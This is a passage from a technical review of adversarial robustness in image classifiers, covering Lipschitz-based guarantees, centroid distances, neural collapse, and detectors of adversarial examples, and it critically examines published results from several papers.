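$$\|\delta\| < \frac{\|f(x) - \mu_2\|^2 - \|f(x) - \mu_1\|^2}{2L\,\|\mu_2 - \mu_1\|}.$$

The proof uses the difference between the two squared distances. Multiplying out the squares shows that when the features move by a vector $d$, this difference changes by $2d^\top(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$. Since $d$ is at most $L\|\delta\|$ long, the difference can shrink by at most $2L\|\delta\|\,\|\mu_2 - \mu_1\|$. The prediction stays the same while the difference is positive. For the input at (0, 3), the squared distances are 109 and 9, so the radius is 100/100, or 1.0, as in the table.

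For more than two classes, Alfarra and colleagues apply the formula to the two nearest centroids, which can overstate the guarantee when the centroids are unevenly spaced. If the example had a third class with its centroid at (0, 4), an input at (4, 0) would be 4 units from its own centroid, 5.7 from the new one and 6 from the one at (10, 0). The formula gives a radius of 0.4 for the two nearest centroids, but the boundary with the class at (10, 0) is closer and limits the radius to 0.2. Calculating the radius for every other class and taking the smallest avoids this error. If all centroids are equally far apart, as in complete neural collapse, both procedures give the same answer.

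A guaranteed radius applies to wrong predictions as well as right ones, so it is of little use if the nearest-centroid rule is inaccurate. Alfarra and colleagues ran k-means on the penultimate features of an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and classified images by the resulting clusters, which lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 21.6%. They conclude that a network has to learn clustered features during training before such a guarantee is useful. But Lee and colleagues found that choosing the nearest class mean by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as softmax, so much of the drop may come from the clusters k-means found rather than from the features.

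### Does a small Lipschitz constant bring inputs closer to centroids?

The abstract of Hess and colleagues' paper includes the claim that networks with a small Lipschitz constant map inputs closer to the centroids. Their argument is a single inequality. If some input $z_k$ has features exactly at $Z_k$, then

$$\|f(x) - Z_k\| \leq L\,\|x - z_k\|.$$

Such an input may not exist, since a ReLU layer can't output a centroid with negative coordinates. Even if it does, rescaling the features changes absolute distances without affecting robustness. Dividing all features in the earlier example by 10 lowers the Lipschitz constant from 5 to 0.5 and reduces the distance from the input at (3, 0) to its centroid from 3 to 0.3. But the distance between the centroids also shrinks, from 10 to 1, and the guaranteed radius is still 0.4.

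What matters is distance relative to the gap between centroids, and here a small Lipschitz constant can have the opposite effect. Suppose each input is a single number, with cats spread evenly between 0 and 1 and trucks between 1.1 and 2.1. Compare two networks that each compute one feature:

- The smooth network multiplies the input by 10. Its Lipschitz constant is 10, and its class centroids are at 5 and 16.
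- The steep network outputs 0 for inputs up to 1 and 10 for inputs from 1.1, with a straight ramp in between. Its Lipschitz constant is 100, and its class centroids are at 0 and 10.

With the nearest-centroid rule, both networks switch from cat to truck at an input of 1.05, so they make the same prediction for every input and are equally robust. But the steep network puts every cat exactly on the cat centroid, while the smooth network, which has the smaller Lipschitz constant, has looser clusters and puts some cats 5 units away.

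The two inequalities behind Theorem 2 explain why. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ belong to different classes and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their distances to their own centroids, then

$$r_1 + r_2 \geq D - L\,\|x_1 - x_2\|.$$

When two classes contain similar inputs, a network with a small Lipschitz constant $L$ has to give those inputs similar features, so they can't both be near their own centroids. Inputs on the edge of a class can be near their centroid only if the features change quickly between the classes. The claim in the abstract therefore doesn't hold in general. Hess and colleagues' mathematics supports the claim that a small $L$ and closeness to a centroid together guarantee robustness, provided the centroids are far enough apart.

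### How loose are the guarantees?

A guarantee can also greatly understate robustness, as it does in the steep network. Every cat there is on the centroid, half the gap is 5 and the Lipschitz constant is 100, so every cat gets a guaranteed radius of 0.05. That is exact for a cat at 1, but a cat at 0 would have to move by 1.05 to change the prediction, which is 21 times the guaranteed radius. The Lipschitz constant is set by the steepest part of the network, even if most inputs are nowhere near it. In the smooth network, the feature margin gives the exact radius for every cat.

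The constant is hard to find for large networks. Hess and colleagues note that calculating it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with two layers, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist, and that the best estimates may be far too high. A simple estimate multiplies the limits of the individual layers. If each of 50 layers can at most double distances, the product is about $10^{15}$. If half the gap is 5, even an input exactly on its centroid would get a guaranteed radius of about $4 \times 10^{-15}$, whereas the smallest step between two colour values in an ordinary image file is about 0.004.

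Even a perfect estimate of the constant would not guarantee robustness for an ordinary network, because a valid guaranteed radius cannot exceed the size of the smallest successful attack. Alfarra and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 8/255 per colour value, and its accuracy fell from 95.01% to 0.00%. Such a change to all 3,072 numbers in an image has a straight-line length of at most 1.74. The true radius, and therefore any guaranteed radius, is at most 1.74 for every correctly classified test image, however close its features are to a centroid. Alfarra and colleagues calculated guaranteed radii on synthetic data, using a three-layer network with 20 hidden units, for which they could estimate the constant tightly. On real images, they measured robustness by attacking the network.

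The usual solution is to build the network so that its Lipschitz constant is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of ten years of work on such networks, notes that a guarantee then takes no more computation than an ordinary prediction. This approach doesn't require centroids. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) gives the standard formula. For straight-line distance, the guaranteed radius of a correct prediction is the gap between the two highest scores divided by $\sqrt{2}L$, where $L$ is now the Lipschitz constant of the scores. If the scores are 4 for cat and 2 for truck and $L$ is 5, the radius is 0.28.

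In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) reduce the looseness by using a local constant. They prove that if a prediction is safe against every movement of the features up to $\varepsilon$, and the network stretches distances near this input by at most $L$, then the prediction is safe against every change to the input up to $\varepsilon/L$. The local constant can be far below the global one. In the steep network, it is zero for a cat at 0.5 as long as the changes keep the input below 1. However, Khan and colleagues enforce their limit by penalizing violations at randomly altered copies of the training images. Random samples can easily miss the direction that an attacker would find, so Khan and colleagues describe the robustness of their networks as empirical rather than certified.

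Much of the looseness disappears if there is no network between the input and the prototypes. For classifiers that compare inputs with prototypes directly, *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives methods for calculating exactly the smallest change that alters the prediction, along with lower bounds that take less computation. But straight-line distance between images is a poor guide to their content, as Khan and colleagues also point out. They report that Voráček and Hein's classifier reached 80.3% accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it used LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares images through the features of a fixed network. That certificate covers altered images within a given LPIPS distance of the original, rather than within a given pixel distance.

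### Abstaining when features can jump

If a network has no useful Lipschitz constant, a tiny change to an input whose features lie on its class centroid may move those features anywhere. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which all natural inputs have whole-number coordinates. The network leaves those inputs unchanged, but any fractional part $u$ adds $(w^\top u)\,w$ to the features, where $w$ is a large random vector that differs from one natural input to the next. Suppose $w$ is (100, 0) at the natural input (1, 2). A change of only 0.1 in each coordinate then sends the features to (1001.1, 2.1). The network works perfectly on natural data, and no distance measured on that data would reveal this sensitivity.

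Balcan and colleagues turn this into a general model of an attacker who can move the features as far as they like, but only along a random line or within a random low-dimensional subspace. They prove that any classifier that must always predict a class is vulnerable on at least one class. For nearly all inputs of that class, a random direction leads to a wrong prediction with a probability of almost one half or more. Their proof uses a ball in feature space so large that nearly all natural data lie close to its centre. At least one class fills no more than half of the ball, so from an input of that class, at least about half of all directions lead to regions assigned to other classes. Tight clusters don't prevent this, because the argument depends on how the classifier divides up the empty space around them.

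The defence is to answer "don't know" when the features are more than a threshold $\tau$ from every training example, and otherwise to predict the class of the nearest one. An attacker who moves along a random line now has to hit a small ball around a training example of another class. If there are $m$ training examples, the nearest one of another class is at distance $r$ and the network has $n$ features, the probability of success is at most

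$$m\left(\frac{\tau}{r}\right)^{n-1}.$$

With 50,000 training examples and a threshold of half the distance $r$, the bound is about $10^{-149}$ for 512 features. For 10 features it is 98, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The proof also works for a detector that stores only class centroids, with the number of centroids in place of $m$.

A detector also has to avoid abstaining on natural inputs, which requires the data to be clustered. Suppose 100 balls of radius $\tau/2$ cover 95% of the natural data, and each ball holds at least 0.1% of it. Balcan and colleagues' theorem then implies that about 9,200 random training examples are enough to keep the abstention rate to at most 5%, with 99% probability.

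The experiments tested the method on CIFAR-10 using networks trained to give similar features to related images. With features learned from class labels, a linear classifier misclassified 5.6% of natural images, and the simulated attacker defeated it every time. A linear boundary extends forever, so a line in almost any direction crosses it somewhere. The detector with $\tau = 2$ reduced the attacker's success rate to 33.4% with almost no abstentions. Deleting training examples within 2 units of another class reduced the success rate further, to 4.8%, and the detector then abstained on 3.3% of natural images. This setting had the lowest sum of those two percentages among the settings tried.

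These figures are not robust accuracies in the usual sense, because the simulated attacker altered feature vectors directly, along random lines, and never had to find an image that produced them. An attacker on a real network chooses the direction and may be able to move the features towards another class's centroid. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that no defence works against an attacker who can move the features any distance in any direction.

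The model does explain why the same position in feature space can look safe by one standard and suspicious by another. In the earlier example, the input at (−20, 0) had the largest guaranteed radius because, with a Lipschitz constant of 5, only a large change could move it across the boundary. Without a Lipschitz bound, an attack may have moved the features that far from all training data, and a large margin offers no protection. Balcan and colleagues note that abstaining near a linear boundary therefore wouldn't stop their attacker, who can always move the features further. In this setting, distance to the training data is a useful sign of tampering, but it doesn't measure how hard the prediction is to change.

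### Checking the region around a centroid

For small networks, a solver can check a region directly, without a Lipschitz constant. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) do this in *DeepSafe* for regions around k-means centroids, but they cluster the inputs rather than the feature vectors. They start with as many clusters as there are labels, then rerun k-means inside any cluster that contains more than one label, until every cluster has a single label. They then draw a region around each centroid, with a radius equal to the average distance from the centroid to the cluster's members, and assume that every input inside should have the cluster's label.

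For each wrong label, a solver called Reluplex searches the region for an input that the network scores at least as high for that label as for the right one. If it proves that no such input exists for any wrong label, the whole region is safe, including untested inputs. Any input it does find is a candidate adversarial example, which a person then has to check.

Gopinath and colleagues first applied this to a network from ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid a collision. The network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. From about 2.7 million labelled inputs, k-means produced 7,100 clusters with more than one member, and the solver had up to 12 hours for each of the 40 densest. It proved 18 of them safe. For nine others it ruled out some wrong labels before time ran out. It reached no result for three, and the paper gives no result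 for another four. It found exceptions in the remaining six clusters, and in four of those the exceptions remained when the search covered only more realistic inputs. Experts on the system confirmed that these were real errors but regarded them as unimportant borderline cases.

The 18 proofs cover only part of each cluster. The clusters are balls in straight-line distance, which Reluplex can't handle, so the proofs use the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates instead. The paper says this sum is never larger than the straight-line distance, when in fact it is never smaller. Gopinath and colleagues are still right that the solver searched only inside the cluster. But in five dimensions the region it searched has only about 5% of the ball's volume, and an exception could exist in the rest.

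On handwritten digits, with 784 inputs per image, the solver found exceptions in all ten of the densest clusters. In eight of them, it found exceptions for every wrong label, and in the two densest, for every wrong label but one. Because distance is measured as the sum of absolute differences, the whole permitted change can be concentrated in a few pixels, so some of these changes may be easy to see. Even so, the results show that inputs near the centre of a dense, consistently labelled cluster don't always have robust predictions.

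## Do adversarial inputs land far from the centroids?

In an ordinary network, adversarial inputs usually land near the centroid of the wrong class. They match that class less closely than its real members do, and in earlier layers they are often still grouped with their original class. Detectors that use these differences catch most attacks aimed only at the classifier, but far fewer when the attacker also knows about the detector.

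### The early hope

The hope that distance would expose attacks goes back to the radial basis function (RBF) networks mentioned earlier, which respond strongly only near stored points. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked an RBF network trained on handwritten digits. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by the same amount, up or down, in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. The network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, against an average of 60.6% on unaltered digits.

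This network had no hidden layers, so its units compared raw pixels. Changing an image by some distance can therefore bring it closer to a stored point by at most that distance. However, Goodfellow and colleagues note that RBF units generalize poorly because they don't tolerate any significant transformation of the input. A deep network can learn features that ignore such transformations, but a small change to the pixels may then move the features a long way. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) combined RBF units with a deep network and a rejection threshold, and reported resistance to several attacks.

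In the same year, Lee and colleagues tested their Mahalanobis detector on four attacks. Besides FGSM, they used BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps, and two attacks that search for a change just large enough to flip the prediction, DeepFool and CW (named after Carlini and Wagner). They used the full method and fitted its layer weights on 10% of the test images. These are the AUROCs for a ResNet:

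| Training data | Attack used for tuning | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | same as tested | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM only | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.781 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-100 | same as tested | 0.998 | 0.969 | 0.853 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM only | 0.998 | 0.964 | 0.820 | 0.910 |
| House numbers | same as tested | 0.996 | 0.972 | 0.957 | 0.922 |
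| House numbers | FGSM only | 0.996 | 0.954 | 0.722 | 0.867 |

The detector separates FGSM images from normal ones almost perfectly, but it has more trouble with DeepFool, especially if it never saw DeepFool images during tuning. This is probably because DeepFool makes very small changes, which leave less of a trace in the features. (The paper's introduction describes the 0.958 for CW as the share of attacked images caught at a fixed threshold. According to the results table, it is an AUROC.)

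Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same numbers, such as 0.959 for CW on CIFAR-10. They also combined the Mahalanobis score with two other scores. The combination had the best AUROC in 22 of 24 settings, but it could do badly on attacks it wasn't tuned on. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC for BIM was 0.995 after tuning on BIM but 0.603 after tuning on FGSM. The Mahalanobis score alone still reached 0.981 after tuning on FGSM. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) reports that its newer method does worse than the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-100 against CW and DeepFool.

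The detector also uses features from earlier layers, so these figures don't establish that attacked images lie far from the centroids in the penultimate layer. When Lee and colleagues scored each block of a DenseNet separately, earlier blocks often detected DeepFool images better than the last block did.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) bases a detector on disagreement between layers. At each layer, the method finds the training examples whose features are most similar to those of the new input (75 per layer in the paper's analysis of attacked images). For each possible class, it counts the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. The class's score is the share of held-back normal images that have a higher count, with each image's count measured against its own correct label. The method predicts the class with the highest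 score, and this score is the prediction's credibility.

Suppose an input has 300 neighbours across a network's four layers. If 240 of them are stop signs, the count for "stop sign" is the remaining 60. If 150 of 750 held-back images have counts above 60, the credibility of "stop sign" is 0.2. Low credibility means the training data support this prediction less well than they support most normal ones.

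Papernot and McDaniel attacked networks trained on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, then compared the network's own accuracy on the altered images with that of their method:

| Training data | Attack | Network alone | Deep k-Nearest Neighbors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | FGSM | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| Handwritten digits | BIM | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| Handwritten digits | CW | 0.7% | 94.4% |
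| House numbers | FGSM | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| House numbers | BIM | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| House numbers | CW | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| Traffic signs | FGSM | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| Traffic signs | BIM | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| Traffic signs | CW | 3.0% | 74.5% |

The method recovers the right label for most CW images because their neighbours in the first layers still come from the original class. It does so for few BIM images, and Papernot and McDaniel suspect this is because BIM gives an image some real characteristics of the wrong class.

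Even when the method predicted the wrong class, it usually assigned low credibility. On the traffic signs, most attacked images had credibility below 0.5, while the softmax confidence for FGSM and BIM images was often above 0.9. In a later article, *How to know when machine learning does not know*, Papernot and Frosst stress that the underlying network is unchanged and that they don't claim it has become robust. The method only makes it easier to notice when a prediction lacks support.

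### Leaping to the wrong centroid

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence on where attacked inputs land, in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They trained two convolutional networks, a VGG and a ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs so that the training features collapsed onto their class centroids. Papyan and colleagues had suggested that such collapse helps a network resist attacks. Su and colleagues tested whether the collapsed arrangement persists when the inputs are attacked.

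They changed each colour value of the training images by up to 8/255, using ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack similar to BIM. Accuracy on the altered images fell to 0%. When they grouped these images by true class, the clusters were no longer neatly arranged. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly disturbed the arrangement, so the size of the change alone can't explain the effect.

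The arrangement reappeared when Su and colleagues grouped the altered images by predicted class. For example, they averaged the features of all the images that the network now classified as "truck" and compared this average with the original truck centroid. Measured from the overall mean of the training features, the angle between the two was generally small, whereas the centroids of two different classes are about 96° apart on CIFAR-10 and 91° apart on CIFAR-100. But the averages differed in length from class to class, and the features of individual images were more spread out than those of normal training images. They call this "cluster leaping".

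The attack was designed only to raise the loss for the correct class, which it could have done by pushing the features far from every centroid instead. In a second experiment, Su and colleagues assigned each image a target, the next class in a fixed order. The attack succeeded on every image. The new class averages were again evenly spread in direction and close to the original centroids, but their lengths differed. The leap also occurred on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Weaker attacks, with limits of 2/255 and 4/255, disturbed the original arrangement less.

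This counts against the simple version of claim 1, that attacked inputs land far from every centroid. But a small angle doesn't always mean a small distance. Suppose the truck centroid is 10 units from the overall mean, and an attacked cat's features lie in a direction 11.4° from the centroid's. If the features are also 10 units from the mean, they are 2.0 units from the truck centroid. If they are 5 or 15 units from the mean, they are 5.2 or 5.6 units from the centroid, respectively. The cosine distance, measured from the overall mean, is 0.02 in all three cases.

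Whether a detector flags the attack then depends on how tightly the real trucks' features cluster. If their standard deviation is 0.25 in the direction the cat deviates, even the shift of 2.0 units is eight standard deviations, so the Mahalanobis distance is large. If it is 2, the same shift is only one standard deviation, which is ordinary. Su and colleagues confirmed Hui and colleagues' finding that features cluster less tightly on test images, which makes an attack harder to detect.

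The angles are also limited because they compare class averages rather than single images. If one attacked image points 40° to the left of the truck centroid and another 40° to the right, their average points exactly at it. The larger spread that Su and colleagues measured suggests that many individual images deviate more than the averages.

This may explain why detectors can find attacked images that seem to belong to another class. When Craighero and colleagues scored each layer of a DenseNet separately, the last layer was apparently the most useful for detecting BIM, an attack very similar to the one that causes the leap. An image can be nearer to the truck centroid than to any other and still have features that are very unusual for a truck. If the unusual part is the length of its feature vector, then scaling features to unit length, which helps so much with unfamiliar objects, would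 remove that difference. Nearest-centroid classification can't help either, since it assigns the image to the wrong class just as softmax does.

### What earlier layers still show

An attack has to change the network's final output, but it may not disturb every earlier layer. Su and colleagues calculated class centroids at each layer of their ordinary networks and assigned each attacked image to the class with the nearest centroid. In early layers, this classified about 40% of attacked images correctly, for both training and test images. The full network classified none of the attacked training images correctly, and random guessing on CIFAR-10 would get 10% right. In these early layers, attacked images also clustered by class as tightly as normal images did.

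The attack targeted the network's final output, not the early-layer rule, so the 40% should not be read as the accuracy of a robust classifier. Su and colleagues note that it is higher than the corresponding figure for networks trained to resist attacks, but that the two aren't directly comparable.

Papernot and McDaniel saw the same change from layer to layer in the labels of neighbouring training examples. In the early layers, the neighbours of attacked traffic signs came from more classes than those of normal signs. Towards the output, the attacked signs' neighbours increasingly came from the wrong class. When Papernot and Frosst gradually increased the alteration to an image, neighbours from the wrong class appeared first at the output layer and last at the layer nearest the input.

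In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks Through Neural Activations*, Annett, Andersen and colleagues (2021) compressed the features of each layer to two dimensions and measured the distance to the centroid of the predicted class. This distance tended to shrink from layer to layer for normal images and grow for attacked ones. An attacked image classified as a truck can still be nearer to the truck centroid than to any other, even if it is further from it than images of real trucks are.

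Their detector checks at each layer whether the nearest centroid belongs to the predicted class, then takes a weighted average of the results. On a subset of ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.74 for CW attacks and 0.66 for FGSM. Their baseline, softmax confidence, scored 0.0067 and 0.085, far below 0.5, because the attacked images nearly always had higher confidence than the normal ones. Flagging the most confident predictions instead would have given AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.92 on the same images, much better than the centroid method.

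Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, measure the cosine similarity between an image's features and each class centroid at every residual block, then add up the similarities for each class. They flag the image if its highest total is low. A normal cat image has features similar to the cat centroid throughout the network. If an attack makes the network classify the cat as a truck, the features are similar to the cat centroid in early blocks and to the truck centroid in later ones, so neither class has a high total. They leave out the final layers because features there have collapsed so much that attacked images are also very similar to some centroid.

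On CIFAR-10, this detector caught 80.28% of attacked images with a ResNet-20 and had an accuracy of 82.8% with a ResNet-18. Sun and colleagues then reclassified the flagged images by a vote of the nearest centroids in three middle layers:

| Network and method | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on attacked images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20, ordinary | 92.03% | 4.91% |
| ResNet-20, vote of middle layers | 82.77% | 44.17% |
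| ResNet-20, trained on attacked images | 77.64% | 52.94% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 92.24% | 4.90% |
| ResNet-18, vote of middle layers | 80.01% | 46.10% |
| ResNet-18, trained on attacked images | 78.48% | 50.74% |

The results for attacked images are close to the 40% that Su and colleagues found. Sun and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that ordinary networks have an overlooked inherent robustness. They used one fixed attack, which wasn't designed to get past the detector or the vote. They also used attacked images to choose the threshold and the voting layers, although they say the method needs no prior information about attacks. The detector also raises many false alarms. Unflagged images keep the network's original prediction, so the drop in accuracy on normal images means that the detector flagged at least 9% of them with the ResNet-20 and 12% with the ResNet-18.

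Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, looked at where in the network the deviation grows. They compared the features of each normal image with those of an altered version at every layer. Let $d_k$ be the squared distance between the two at layer $k$, divided by the number of features. The growth from one layer to the next is then, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero,

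$$A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k}.$$

If $d$ is 0.010, 0.012, 0.300 and 0.350 at four successive layers, it grows by factors of 1.2, 25 and about 1.2, so nearly all the growth happens in one step. Yun and colleagues first recorded how large these factors get under harmless alterations, as a reference. Across 12 combinations of network and dataset, an average of 87.5% of attacked images exceeded this reference in at least one step, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. In attacked images, the largest step accounted for about 70% of the total growth.

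A detector can't calculate these factors because it doesn't have the original version of an attacked image. Yun and colleagues therefore train small networks on normal images to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last layer. If an attack makes a cat's features look like a truck's only in the last layers, the reconstruction should be truck-like and fail to match the cat-like features that the earlier layers produced. The full detector also tests how stable the prediction is under slight transformations of the image. It doesn't use class centroids, but like the centroid methods it relies on the contrast between early and late layers.

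However, no single layer is best against every attack. In Craighero and colleagues' comparison on the DenseNet, the middle layers detected FGSM best on all three datasets, but the best layer for DeepFool and CW depended on the dataset. A detector that combines several layers doesn't have to rely on one, but it still needs a weight for each, and weights that suit one attack may not suit another.

### Networks trained on attacked images

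The leap comes from ordinary training. Su and colleagues also studied adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images generated anew throughout training. They trained the network until it classified all the training images correctly, with and without the attack. The features of both kinds of image then collapsed around the same centroids. Attacked images of cats stayed near the cat centroid, though on average farther from it than unaltered ones. The nearest-centroid rule therefore also classified the attacked training images correctly.

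In such a network, a small distance to the centroid is a good sign even for an attacked image, because the network still classifies it correctly. This result holds for the training images, but on the test images Su and colleagues report less than 40% accuracy under attack, and the features of the attacked images no longer form the neat arrangement.

A second method, TRADES, trains the network on normal images and adds a penalty when its predictions for an image and an altered version of that image differ. Networks trained this way were also robust, but their features did not collapse, even though training had driven both parts of the loss to zero. The measure of within-class spread was roughly ten times as high as in adversarially trained networks, for both normal and attacked images, and the centroids did not spread out evenly. Su and colleagues conclude that a network doesn't need neural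 collapse to be robust. A distance threshold for one robust network may therefore be useless for another, even if both resist attacks about equally well.

### When the attacker knows about the detector

Most of the results so far come from fixed attacks, which are designed to fool the classifier without accounting for the detector. They reasonably model an attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists. A stricter test assumes an informed attacker, who knows how the detector works and tries to evade it too. *GraphRectify* (2026) and *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) both describe how published detectors based on hidden features have lost much of their power in such tests.

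Papernot and McDaniel included such a test in their original paper. The attacker changed the prediction of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors for 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70.0% of house numbers. For house numbers, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit of 8/255, and many of the successful images had become ambiguous or looked like the new digit to a person, so it is debatable whether the method was wrong about them. Discussing a later attack by other researchers, Papernot and Frosst add that changing the prediction isn't enough to defeat the method, because the altered image also needs high credibility. The images from that attack mostly had low credibility.

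Craighero and colleagues did not test informed attackers. They expected fooling three different scores at once to be difficult, but left testing this for future work. Their AUROCs, like those of Lee and colleagues, therefore measure only how well the scores detect fixed attacks.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed their detector for informed attackers. It leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the verifier, which begins as a copy of the classifier and learns to recover the correct label from attacked images. If the classifier predicts "truck", the detector rejects the image when the verifier's probability for "truck" is too low. Each class has its own threshold, set to reject about 5% of normal images.

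They tested it against informed attackers under two kinds of limit. The first lets each colour value change by up to 8/255, as in the verifier's training. The second limits the straight-line length of the whole change to 3.0, a kind of limit the verifier had not trained on.

| Training data | AUROC, limit per colour value | Attacks accepted | AUROC, limit on total length | Attacks accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
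| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 57.2% | 0.645 | 95.6% |
| House numbers | 0.808 | 56.9% | 0.715 | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 0.799 | 51.3% | 0.879 | 37.6% |

Even this detector accepts more than half of the successful attacks of the kind it was trained on. It accepts nearly all of the other kind on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, but not on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. Image size may explain the difference. As calculated earlier, a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value allows a total length of at most 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, so a limit of 3.0 on total length allows larger changes than those the verifier was trained on. STL-10 images have nine times as many pixels, so at full size the 8/255 limit allows a length of up to 5.2, and the 3.0 limit is stricter.

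Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked a simplified Mahalanobis detector directly, using the detector's own score, and report that the verifier substantially outperformed it under the limit per colour value. They then tested how much a centroid-like reference contributes to the verifier. For each class, they select up to 256 hidden units and store the median activation of each, instead of the mean. During training, the distance to these class patterns helps generate attacked images that resemble the wrong class internally, so that the verifier learns from harder examples. Leaving the patterns out only slightly reduced the verifier's ability to detect attacks. Most of its advantage came from training against informed attackers, and the class patterns mainly improved its accuracy on normal images.

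## Are ordinary inputs far from their centroid easier to misclassify?

Classifiers often make more mistakes on ordinary inputs that lie far from the training data, but softmax confidence usually predicts those mistakes better than distance does. It is less clear whether a correct prediction is easier to overturn when the input is far from its centroid. Related measures suggest that it is, but no published study appears to compare each input's centroid distance with the smallest adversarial change that overturns its prediction.

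Whether a network misclassifies an input is a separate question from whether a small change to the input would overturn a correct prediction. For example, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, found that networks classified handwritten 1s with very high confidence, but that unusually small changes could alter the prediction.

### Distance between softmax outputs

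Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, used distance to decide which predictions a person should check. They measured distances between softmax outputs instead of feature vectors, and defined the centroid of a class as the mean softmax output of the training images that the network correctly assigned to that class. With ten classes, each output is a list of ten probabilities. The centroids lie close to the corners of the space of possible outputs, where one class has a probability of 1.

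The experiments used a small convolutional network on handwritten digits and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. The threshold for each class was the smallest distance between its centroid and any misclassified image, and all predictions below the threshold were expected to be correct. The thresholds seemed to exclude very few correct predictions. Only 4 of the 9,838 correctly classified test digits and 4 of the 9,873 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images were at or beyond them.

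However, this clean separation follows from how they measured the distance. The misclassified test digits were about 1 unit from the centroid on average, and some were 1.40 away. With ten classes, no output can be more than about 0.95 from the corner of the class it predicts, so these must be distances to the centroid of the correct class. A wrong prediction gives the correct class a probability of at most 0.5, so the output is at least $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71, from that class's corner. The smallest distances they found for misclassified training digits, between 0.69 and 0.72 depending on the digit, are almost exactly this limit.

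A system in use doesn't know the correct class. It has to measure the distance to the nearest centroid or to that of the predicted class, and a confident mistake is very close to both. Sikar, Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, give results for the digit network in which every mistake lies within 0.8 of a centroid, so these distances can't all be to the correct class. The network misclassified 926 of the 60,000 training images, or 1.54%. Their counts give these error rates on each side of the threshold:

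| Threshold | Predictions deferred to a person | Errors among accepted predictions | Errors among deferred predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0.13% | 1.46% | 65.8% |
| 0.50 | 1.3% | 0.96% | 44.4% |
| 0.30 | 2.8% | 0.58% | 35.0% |
| 0.10 | 6.1% | 0.24% | 21.7% |
| 0.05 | 8.2% | 0.16% | 17.0% |

Inputs far from their centroid are misclassified more often. At a threshold of 0.30, deferred predictions are wrong about 60 times as often as accepted ones. But at every threshold in the table, some accepted predictions are wrong. At 0.70, close to the thresholds from the 2024 paper, the system would accept 876 of the 926 mistakes, and at 0.05 it would still accept 87. These figures come from training images, although Sikar and colleagues report similar trends on test images and for the vision transformer.

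### Does this distance add anything to softmax confidence?

It can add very little, because the distance and the confidence come from the same ten probabilities. Let $p$ be the top probability, and treat the centroid as if it were exactly at the corner. If the remaining probability all goes to one rival class, the distance is

$$\sqrt{(1-p)^2 + (1-p)^2} = 1.41\,(1-p).$$

If it is spread evenly over the other nine classes, the distance is

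$$\sqrt{(1-p)^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{9}} = 1.05\,(1-p).$$

Every other case falls between these two. A threshold of 0.30 therefore defers all predictions with confidence below about 0.72 and accepts all above about 0.79. The distance makes a difference only between those values, where it ranks a prediction with one strong rival as riskier than one with several weak rivals. That may be sensible, but the gap between the two highest probabilities would give similar information without centroids.

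Grouping the digits by centroid also hardly changes their classification. When Sikar and colleagues ran k-means on the softmax outputs, starting from these centroids, it put all but two of the more than 59,000 correctly classified digits into the cluster of their own class. One exception was a six that the network had given a probability of 0.495 of being a six and 0.491 of being a five. Its softmax output was slightly closer to the centroid for five (0.696) than to the one for six (0.697).

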